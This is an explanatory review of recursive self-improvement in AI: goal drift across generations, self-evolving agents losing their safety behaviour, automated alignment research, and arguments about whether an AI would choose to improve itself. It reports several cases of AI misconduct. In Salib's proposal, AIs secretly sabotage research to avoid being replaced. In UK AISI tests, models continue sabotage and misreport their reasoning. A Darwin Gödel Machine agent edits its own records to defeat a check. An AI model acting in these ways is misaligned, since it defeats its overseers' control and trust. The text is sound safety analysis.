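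A system could avoid bad changes to itself by requiring a proof before each one. Everitt and colleagues describe one such design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Proof becomes harder when an agent builds a successor that will build its own successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this pattern an agent "tiling itself" and asks how the original agent could trust that the later ones have similar goals.

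Suppose the parent takes only actions it can prove safe, and its successor will do the same, using the same axioms and rules of logic. The parent can't check every action in advance, because the successor will meet situations the parent never considered. It therefore needs a general guarantee that if the successor can prove an action safe, the action really is safe. Since both use the same logic, this amounts to a guarantee about the parent's own proofs.

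A theorem by the logician Martin Löb stops a parent AI from proving that whenever a successor with the same logic proves an action safe, the action is safe. The theorem says that if a sufficiently powerful logical system can prove that a statement is true if the system can prove it, then the system can also prove the statement itself. A parent that proved the guarantee for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones, which would make its proofs worthless. This is called the Löbian obstacle. The parent can still vouch for a successor that uses a weaker logic, but each generation then has to reason with weaker axioms than the last, even if it runs faster or knows more about the world.

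The obstacle depends on the demand for certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. The paper sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. It studies versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it saw its evidence.

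Those results are about idealized agents. Developers of neural networks test new models and don't try to prove them safe in this sense, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them. But testing leaves some chance that the successor has the wrong goals, and an improvement loop takes that chance again with every generation.

### Thirty generations

Suppose each generation keeps the goals of the one before with probability 0.98. The chance that all 30 generations do so is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each generation would need a probability of about 0.998.

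Multiplying the probabilities in this way treats the generations as independent, which is a strong assumption. Successive models may share training methods, data and even weights, and the same team may test them with the same tools. At the other extreme, the only uncertainty would be whether the training method preserves goals, so either all 30 generations would keep their goals or none would. The chance of keeping them would then be 0.98 for the whole chain as well as for each generation.

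Shared causes of failure therefore raise the probability of an unbroken chain above 0.55, but they also make a failure harder to notice. A test that misses a problem in one generation will probably miss it in the next, so 29 later apparent successes may add little to the evidence from the first. The chance that each generation passes on its goals might also fall as the systems become more complex. Goals can also change slightly rather than being fully kept or lost, and these small changes may add up or cancel out.

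### Drift in experiments

The figure of 0.98 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real value. But Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents still behave safely as they improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows to handle a task).

Shao and colleagues studied changes to weights using models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. In one system, a single model alternated between inventing coding problems and solving them. Safety scores fell in all the models trained on self-generated data, even when that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual when the researchers ran 200 steps of this training and tested the models every ten steps. A separate agent, which operated a computer and planned its own lessons based on its failures, stopped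 refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model's weights are frozen, if its scaffolding lets it learn from its own notes. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With its notes available, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

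In another memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied actions that had earned good feedback at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the record, none of the models behaved unsafely in these cases. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

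Changing the workflow also made an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues let a program improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, selecting only for performance. The resulting workflow made a seemingly harmless change: it generated three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when it was the most dangerous.

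The tool experiments are weaker evidence about drift because they did not compare the agents with earlier versions. Agents that made tools and then reused them behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in software from the internet, the model that refused most often, out of six, declined to turn it into a tool only 7.28 percent of the time. These results may reflect a lack of skill more than a change in the agents' goals.

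Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent. Extra safety training after one model's self-training raised its safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its score before self-training. A warning to check outside software for danger worked better, raising refusals from 7.28 to 69 percent for the best model.

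These results don't contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because none of the agents compared its future behaviour with its present goals before accepting a change. The procedures that changed them selected for success at tasks, and the agents became less cautious as a side effect. In this respect they are closer to the ignorant agent than to the realistic one. A fall in refusals also doesn't prove that an agent has acquired a new goal. But this kind of drift may be more pressing for an owner than the kind theorists worried about, because it can happen without the agent intending it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

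A trait can also pass from one model to another without anyone noticing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats anyway, and when asked for its favourite animal it might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model.

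If this happens when developers train a successor on an older model's output, then reading or filtering the data won't reliably keep a bad trait out. It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and adjusting a small set of added ones. If that is right, a developer who trains all of a successor's weights may face less risk. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the training it offers to customers.

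### A guarantee that each system passes on

If goals can drift by accident, perhaps each system could be made responsible for the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such threats. But a system that refuses might still help build a successor that would not refuse. The paper therefore suggests that system *n* should refuse to help create system *n* + 1 unless system *n* + 1 will carry the same guarantee.

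Patell and Guest present this as speculative. Developers can't yet make a single AI system refuse reliably, and making refusal last through many generations would presumably be harder. System *n* would also need a way to tell whether its successor has the guarantee, which brings back the problem of testing. And anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so the guarantee would have to be protected from people as well.

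Patell and Guest note that people may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and that this mechanism, if it worked, would deliberately suppress their ability to do so. Someone could also use it to lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. The AI would then resist its owner's corrections as the realistic agent does, but because it was designed to.

Each system could instead guarantee that people can switch off and retrain its successor, without guaranteeing that the successor has any particular goal. This might avoid some of these problems, because it would leave room to fix mistakes. But such a guarantee would be no easier to build, and the owner would still have to make sure that nobody trained a successor without the older system's help.

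### Letting AI do the alignment research

Another proposal is to have each generation of AI help make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a programme. People first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2. The hope is that each step is small enough for the previous agent to manage.

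Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside two more obvious ways the plan could fail: Agent 0 could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make the next agent safe.

Their main reason is that much of alignment research consists of judgments that people are bad at checking. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. If research agents are trained on human approval, their remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. In one hypothetical case, an agent setting up a test for scheming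 gives a file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

The evidence is also hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the probability of scheming starts at 50 percent and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming, ten independent papers would reduce that probability to about 0.1 percent. If the shared theory makes the ten papers only as informative as one, the probability is still 33 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for research by AI agents than for research by humans, because the agents that write the papers may share weights and training.

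In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes, but here the mistake might be discovered only after the developer had deployed a dangerous AI. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches. One is to train agents on easier tasks, hoping the skill carries over, and the other is to break hard judgments into parts that people can check. They think neither is ready, because nobody can yet predict when skills will carry over, and existing methods for combining the parts don't handle evidence with shared weaknesses.

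Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because creating the AI that takes over the research is the last piece of alignment work that people do. If they have no further involvement, the combined system they set going is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. He allows one possible exception, an AI that could simulate people faithfully enough to keep consulting them, but this isn't feasible today. Conitzer thinks that some help from capable AI is a good idea, and that an automated process would be better than none if self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but he calls relying on one a "Hail Mary".

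Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not answer this objection. Conitzer compares that person to a judge deciding bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will probably find it harder to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment of an even more capable AI.

Some evidence supports the more modest use of AI as a research assistant. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The human comparison group was 28 people, each with at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure, though researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. The study didn't test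 whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in an improvement loop would probably undergo. Its results also may not carry over to the open-ended, hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

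## Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

If self-improvement can change a system's goals, a system that cares about its present goals has a reason to avoid it. But the system also has a reason to improve itself, because greater capability helps it achieve almost any goal. Which reason is stronger matters to an owner who wants to prevent self-improvement, because an AI that would rather stay as it is needs much less supervision than one that looks for ways around a ban.

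### The case for improvement

Omohundro treats changing oneself as an action with unusually lasting effects. A chess robot that finds a good move may win one more game, but if it finds a better way to search for moves, it plays a little better in every later game. A system that chooses actions by their long-run results will therefore value such changes highly, even if its programmers never mentioned improvement. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that this applies to any system that acts to achieve a goal, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or some other design. Exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to use as little computing power as possible, are rare.

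Suppose the robot plays 100 games a day and wins 50. It could stop for ten days to rewrite its search program and then win 60 a day. Over 1,000 days, it would win 50,000 games without the rewrite and 990 × 60 = 59,400 with it. But if its owner were going to scrap it in less than 60 days, the rewrite would leave it with fewer wins.

The rewrite might also change the robot's goal by mistake. Omohundro warned that a change which subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future, so he expected such systems to study themselves closely and state their goals clearly before changing anything. Let *q* be the chance that the rewrite gives the robot a different goal and it never wins another game. The rewrite is then worth 59,400 × (1 − *q*) games, which is more than 50,000 only if *q* is below about 0.16.

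Omohundro expected careful systems to find many changes that pass a test like this. If the main arguments against him are right, *q* is often too high, at least for the improvements that would worry an owner most.

### A paperclip maker that can't control its helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) modelled an AI that turns down the chance to become more powerful. He started from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible eventually uses all the world's resources to do so.

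Gans places this AI in a "jungle" economy, a model in which agents take things by force instead of trading. A stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Force consumes no resources, and weak agents can't join together. Human strengths run from 0 to 1. In his first proposition, which puts the thought experiment in mathematical form, an AI with a strength above 1 takes everything, provided it can always turn more resources into more paperclips.

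A new AI has no strength, however, and must acquire it. The second proposition gives conditions under which the AI will continue until it is as strong as the strongest human and can take everything. Roughly, each further step must gain the AI more resources than it uses. For example, suppose ten people own 10 units each. Overtaking the weakest person must use no resources, because the AI starts with nothing, and overtaking each of the others uses 6 units. The AI gains more than it uses at every step, so it takes all 100 units and uses 54 of them to gain strength. If overtaking each of the strongest three people used 12 units instead, the AI would stop after the seventh person. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI getting its start by persuading people or trading with them.

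Gans then asks how the AI would acquire this strength. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, because specialists learn faster, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. This puts the paperclip maker in the position its owner was in. Gans says an agent faces a control problem if the AI it switches on has different interests, is stronger than the agent, and wants more than it could take from agents no stronger than the one that switched it on.

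A power specialist would give the paperclip maker this problem. It would use whatever resources it could take to gain more power, and it could take everything from the paperclip maker, which has a strength of 0. The paperclip maker could then make no paperclips, though it can make some on its own. The third proposition is that it therefore does not switch the specialist on. Gans concludes that an AI like the paperclip maker would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, so switching it on would leave people no worse off.

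Gans doubts that the paperclip maker could solve this problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over everything it acquires. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished its job, or that it wouldn't need more power later. It would therefore keep itself running and go on gaining power, using resources that the paperclip maker could otherwise use to make paperclips.

Even if all this is right, the AI in the model still improves itself. It switches on research AIs that might learn to make paperclips from new materials, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. The model therefore predicts only that the AI will avoid improvements that lead to power, and it assumes that research doesn't also produce power. That assumption seems doubtful, because an AI that was good at research would probably also discover software flaws and invent machines that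 someone could use as weapons.

Gans acknowledges that much of his argument depends on the new AI being a separate agent. If a single AI could learn to gain power itself while keeping its original goal, his second proposition would apply again and the AI might take everything. He says he can't settle in his paper whether this is possible.

### Why a successor might want something else

Salib finds Gans's assumptions too strong and tries to reach a similar conclusion without them. He takes the standard reasons for people to worry about AI more capable than themselves and applies them to an AI deciding whether to build a more capable one. When he says an AI would "fear" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

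Suppose the paperclip maker trains a successor with a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores an AI's work during training. If the formula credits each AI only with the paperclips it makes, the two will compete for steel, and the successor will be better at getting it. The first AI could instead give both AIs a shared score, so that each benefits from the other's work. Salib thinks even this wouldn't be safe, because the first AI may not care about the score at all.

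His reason is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. He cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key, though it needed only half of them. Salib expects this to be normal in capable AIs because many different goals earn nearly the same reward in training, and a concrete goal such as collecting keys is easier to plan around than an abstract one.

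A paperclip maker that earned its reward by bending metal might therefore come to value bending for its own sake. Its successor might discover that casting is quicker and come to value casting. The successor would get a better official score, but its parent would consider it worse because it didn't value bending. The parent couldn't copy its real goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of weights in a form that nobody, including the parent, can yet read. Salib concludes that aligning a successor, meaning giving it the goals its maker intends, would be about as hard for an AI as for people. An AI would run the same risk if it retrained its own weights.

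This is a more convincing reason to expect a high *q* than Gans's assumption about specialists, because it is based on how developers actually train neural networks. It applies much less to improvements that need no training.

### Which ability comes first

A reason to avoid self-improvement can only influence an AI that recognises it. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. He gives each of the six possible orders a preliminary rating for how dangerous it would be to humanity.

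| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
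| Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely. To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways. He thinks this knowledge is enough to see the risk, whereas improvement also takes advanced skill in machine learning. He expects alignment to come last, because there are many more ways to build a capable successor than one that is both capable and aligned. Humans fit the same pattern, since most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

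The different ratings for the fourth and fifth orders are hard to justify. In both, the AI can already align a successor by the time it learns to improve itself, so it has no reason to wait. But Salib later argues that alignment is likely to come before improvement only if it is the easier problem. Since people can already improve AI, they would then probably solve alignment soon too. If alignment were easier even than seeing the risk, it would have to arise more or less by itself, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent AI discovers the same moral truths. He still considers only the first order, in which improvement is easier than seeing the risk, moderately or highly dangerous.

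He predicts from the third order that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He was more cautious on a podcast by Lawfare, the legal publication that released the paper in 2024, saying that the danger of recursive self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests.

This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that an AI that sees a risk will avoid it. Many people who understand the dangers of advanced AI are building it anyway. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk one AI poses to another, but a model can explain a risk without acting on it. An AI might also improve itself by trial and error without understanding much about its own goals.

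Recursive self-improvement could begin even if only one AI chose it. If ten AIs could improve themselves and each independently had a 10 percent chance of taking the risk, the chance that at least one took it would be about 65 percent.

### Whether AIs would restrain one another

Salib recognises that a race could lead AIs to improve themselves even if each would prefer that none did. He thinks they might coordinate to avoid this more easily than people could. AIs may be able to show one another their code, which would make promises easier to check, and an AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could partly infer the copy's plans. Few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first, and the first one would have no others to coordinate with.

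People could still build more capable AIs themselves, so Salib suggests that existing AIs might try to stop them. The AIs could corrupt research data, add bugs to code, damage hardware, or produce false results that lead researchers to dead ends. They would have a reason to do this even without the danger of a misaligned successor, because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

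Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. But an AI that secretly ruins its owner's research to prevent an upgrade has already escaped the owner's control, without improving itself. If his reasoning is right, the motive that discourages an AI from improving itself also encourages it to resist being replaced.

### Improvements that hardly touch the goal

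In an online discussion of the paper, several readers objected that many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. An AI could run on faster processors, learn more about the world, make copies of itself, or train narrow programs to do particular jobs.

Salib argues in his paper that copies of an AI whose goal is to maximise "the metal that AI1 bends" might each want to do the bending themselves, and so become competitors. He expects goals of this kind to be common, because training usually has to reward an AI for what it does itself. He also argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get better hardware, which people would probably notice. A very large increase in speed, he adds, might change the AI's priorities, much as a human mind running thousands of times faster would find ordinary conversation far too slow.

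These answers only partly succeed. One reader suggested that an AI could delete each copy after a short task and forbid it to make further copies. An AI also doesn't need a chip factory if it can rent computing time or break into other people's machines. In the discussion, Salib conceded that a small increase in speed was unlikely to alter an AI's goals, and he proposed counting only improvements that might alter them. He thought safer improvements would probably bring smaller gains.

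That concession makes his conclusion much narrower than his title. If the chess robot can move to a faster computer with almost no risk to its goal, *q* is close to 0 and Omohundro's argument applies in full. If Turchin's guess about the gains from extra hardware is roughly right, this kind of improvement alone could weaken an owner's control. A series of fairly safe improvements might also make the AI better at judging whether a riskier one would preserve its goals.

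Another reader suggested that an AI could change its weights in small steps, test itself after each, and restore a backup if its goals had changed. Salib replied that the changed AI would have the new goals and want to keep them. To stop in time, the AI would have to predict the change just before it happened, which might require reading its own weights. Salib's reply is a good one if the changed version decides whether to restore the backup, but less persuasive if the original stays in charge and tests an isolated copy. Even then, the tests could miss a change in goals.

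Some goals may also be easier to pass on than others. One reader argued that an AI that only wants paperclips could fairly easily check whether a successor shared its goal, while one with complicated human values would have to be more careful. Fear of self-improvement would then restrain the AIs that people trust most and do little to restrain the dangerous ones. Another reader replied that the number of values may matter less than the difficulty of getting any value reliably into another system. That seems right for trained networks, since training on a simple scoring formula can still produce unexpected goals. But the first reader's worry would be justified if an AI could write a simple goal directly into its successor's code.

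### An AI that waits is not yet safe

If an AI does hold back from improving itself until it has solved alignment, it will then know how to give a successor its own goals and will no longer have that reason to wait. Its owner will still have reason to worry, because the AI's goals may differ from the owner's.

Salib accepts this, but argues that the pause helps because it gives people a chance to solve alignment first and correct existing AIs. People could waste that chance by pushing AI beyond human ability through ordinary research, since more capable AIs would probably solve alignment before people did. If he is right, an owner gains some extra time, provided that the owner and everyone else use it well.

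Waiting may also leave the AI worse off. Suppose the owner will scrap the chess robot after 400 days unless it starts playing better. Staying as it is would now bring only 20,000 wins, while a successful rewrite would still bring 59,400. The robot therefore does better to rewrite itself as long as *q* is below about 0.66, up from 0.16 before. A powerful rival with different goals could have the same effect. One reader said he would create a much more capable "child" with only a rough version of his values if the alternative was the destruction of everything he cared about.

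An owner can't remove this pressure by promising never to replace the AI, because the AI might not believe the promise and competitors might build something better. The danger comes from an AI that expects improvement to help it survive, so a shutdown it can't avoid can discourage self-improvement. If the owner is certain to scrap the robot in 30 days whatever it does, a ten-day rewrite is a waste of time.

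### Models that improve other models on request

All these arguments concern an AI that weighs its goals and decides for itself. Salib leaves out AI systems that people use to improve AI but that have no understanding of their own goals. He calls them a serious danger but doesn't count them as self-improving in his sense. Today's models don't fit neatly into either group, since they can discuss their own situation at length but usually work on other models because somebody asked them to. A developer can use such a model's help to build a successor even if the model doesn't want one.

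Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tested whether models do help. In a post on its early results, UK AISI explained that a model might sabotage work on future models if it had learned to protect its own capabilities or those of its successors. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant at an AI company: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Another AI model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands.

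Each task involved monitoring or changing the behaviour of an AI model. For example, the assistant might have to write training data that would make the model less inclined to preserve itself. Souly and colleagues varied whether the model was the assistant itself or a separate candidate, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Every task gave the assistant ways to do the work badly on purpose.

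Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some attempts, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused openly, including when the work would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training or deployment.

These refusals mostly depended on the purpose of the research, and the models described the work they refused as inappropriate or concerning. One task began as an attempt to improve a model's mathematics, but the AI playing the user turned it into teaching a model to solve students' homework for them instead of helping them learn. Models sometimes refused that task, which looks more like an objection to how people would use the model than like the reluctance Salib predicted, which would come from fear of a more capable rival.

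Later models were more willing. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. None sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two most recent, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. If more capable models were more reluctant to work on their successors, the newest models would be expected to refuse more often. How developers train a model may affect its willingness more than how well it understands the risk.

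The results were less reassuring when UK AISI gave the models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a record that included reasoning about it, what the model told the user differed from its reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model might inherit such a record if several models worked on the same project, but these results are weak evidence of whether a model would start sabotage by itself.

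All four newer models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when UK AISI asked them to, so they may have behaved better in the tests than they would in real use. The tests also focused on safety research, whereas Salib's argument concerns making a successor more capable. And the models were following instructions, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would improve themselves if left alone. No published experiment seems to give a model a free choice between staying as it is and becoming more capable at some risk to its goals, so the disagreement between Omohundro and Salib rests almost entirely on theory.

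## Designs that are meant not to improve themselves

If an owner doesn't know whether Omohundro or Salib is right about what an AI would choose, they could try to remove the choice. Several proposed designs are meant to make an AI unable to improve itself or give it no reason to, but each blocks only some routes to improvement. The simplest is a frozen model.

### Freezing the weights

Freezing a network prevents changes to its weights and architecture, so the owner can test it once and know that the same network will be running a year later. But an agent's scaffolding can still change. Such changes made the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied less cautious, and they can also make an agent more capable.

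The best-known demonstration is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which coding agents rewrite their own scaffolding while the model inside them stays frozen. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires proofs that Zhang and colleagues considered impossible in practice, so they tested each change instead.

The system began with a single agent, made up of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. It then repeated the following cycle 80 times:

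1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that scored well and have had few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt 200.

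Only about half of the new agents could still edit code, but the best one solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software. The first agent solved 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A human programmer might have made the same kinds of changes. For example, the agents learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

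So freezing the weights did not prevent self-improvement, and Zhang and colleagues did not intend it as a safeguard. They write that agents could in principle rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but they left this for later work because training is expensive and complicated.

Two comparison runs on SWE-bench help show where the gains came from. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so the agent doing the improving never got better at it, and the best score was 39 percent. In the other, agents modified themselves, but the program kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, and the best score was 23 percent. The archive, which people designed and the agents could not edit, therefore mattered more than letting each agent modify itself. The gap between 39 and 50 percent is somewhat uncertain, because on 200 tasks chance alone would typically move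 a score near 50 percent by about 3.5 points.

The gains had other limits. Picking the best of many agents favours lucky ones. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks used during the search, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues say the resulting agent still fell short of the best commercial ones. They also assumed that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks will be better at modifying itself, and they expected the frozen model to limit how far the process could go.

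The new scaffolding helped some models more than others. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, the agents had used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks, and the best scaffolding added little more than a point when the researchers switched to either of two Claude models. Some of the agents' discoveries may therefore have only compensated for one model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models also need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, so gains of this size may be harder to repeat.

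Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that has more to do with control. Claude sometimes made up a tool's results without running the tool, so they set the system to fix this and scored each agent out of 2. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, but it had changed its own records so that the check no longer detected the fault, even though it had been told to leave that part alone. This happened more often when the agents could see the checking code.

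That agent may not have intended to deceive anyone, since the program selected for high scores and this change produced one. But an owner can't safely rely on an agent's records if the agent can edit the code that writes them. Zhang and colleagues could trace what happened because they kept every version. They also ran the agents in isolation with strict time limits, and found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour.

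### Later self-modifying agents

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two newer systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants, so an agent with a modest score can be worth developing if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its scaffolding, mainly its tools, while it works on a task. This would make it difficult for an owner to inspect each new version, because the new version first appears in the middle of a job.

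People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a 2026 system called Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and credits this approach with gains in more than one field. Hyperagents comes closer to Yampolskiy's idea of a system that improves its own ability to improve, though its weights need not change either.

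An owner can respond by freezing the scaffolding too, so that the agent can read its own code but not change it. Turchin suggests keeping the program in memory that is physically separate from its working memory. This would rule out the kind of improvement Zhang and colleagues demonstrated, as long as the separation held. It would also make the agent less useful, because the agent could no longer repair a faulty tool or keep a program it might need again.

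### Removing memory and limiting hardware

A stricter design starts every task from the same state, with no notes from earlier ones, so neither lessons nor bad habits can build up. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, for example, could not have learned to grant unreasonable refunds without its record of past ratings.

However, work can accumulate outside the agent. A coding assistant with no memory of yesterday may still open the same files today and continue from the code it wrote. If those files contain the training code for an AI model, improvements to that code build up from one session to the next. A long task also gives the agent time to improve its methods before the next reset.

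In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting an AI to roughly human ability. They borrow the idea from chatbots that make typing errors to seem human, and from video games whose villains miss their first shot to give the player a chance. For a general AI, they recommend restricting computing speed, working memory and storage, and perhaps building in some human biases.

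Some of their numbers are out of date. They suggest allowing an AI no more computing power than a human brain, citing Bostrom's estimate of at most 10¹⁷ operations per second. One advanced AI chip now performs roughly 10¹⁵, so the limit would allow about a hundred chips. They also consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 12. A 10-gigabyte limit would rule out the largest language models, but a model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, fits into 4 gigabytes and holds a good deal of the information in Wikipedia.

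Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that hardware limits are not enough, because a system with a person's speed and memory might still think much better than a person. They therefore also assume software limits that would stop the AI from changing its own hardware or buying computing power online. Preventing self-improvement depends on these software limits, but they say less about how to build them. Matching human weaknesses exactly is also hard. They argue that fully describing what people can and can't do would be as difficult as building a machine that could pass for a person in any conversation.

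An owner worried mainly about self-improvement could make a system poor only at programming and AI research, leaving its other abilities alone. This would limit its work on scaffolding and successors, but programming is one of the main things people use these systems for.

### Many small gains

Closing most routes to self-improvement may still allow a large total improvement. Turchin lists 30 routes and assumes that gains of different kinds multiply. If they do, an owner could close 20 of the routes and the system could still become about 1,000 times better without recursion, through one doubling on each of the other ten.

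The combined improvement depends heavily on the size of each gain. If the remaining ten routes bring gains of 20 percent each, they compound to only about sixfold. Turchin guesses that a confined AI with no access to new hardware could improve its performance 10 to 1,000 times through learning and better rules for thinking, but he doesn't derive this range from measurements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a small test of whether gains combine. On SWE-bench, the original agent scored 20 percent with Claude 3.5 and 19 percent with Claude 3.7. With the improved scaffolding, the same change of model raised the score from 50 to 59.5 percent, so gains can reinforce one another. On Polyglot, though, much of the gain disappeared when the researchers changed the model, so an estimate that multiplies 30 gains together is probably far too high.

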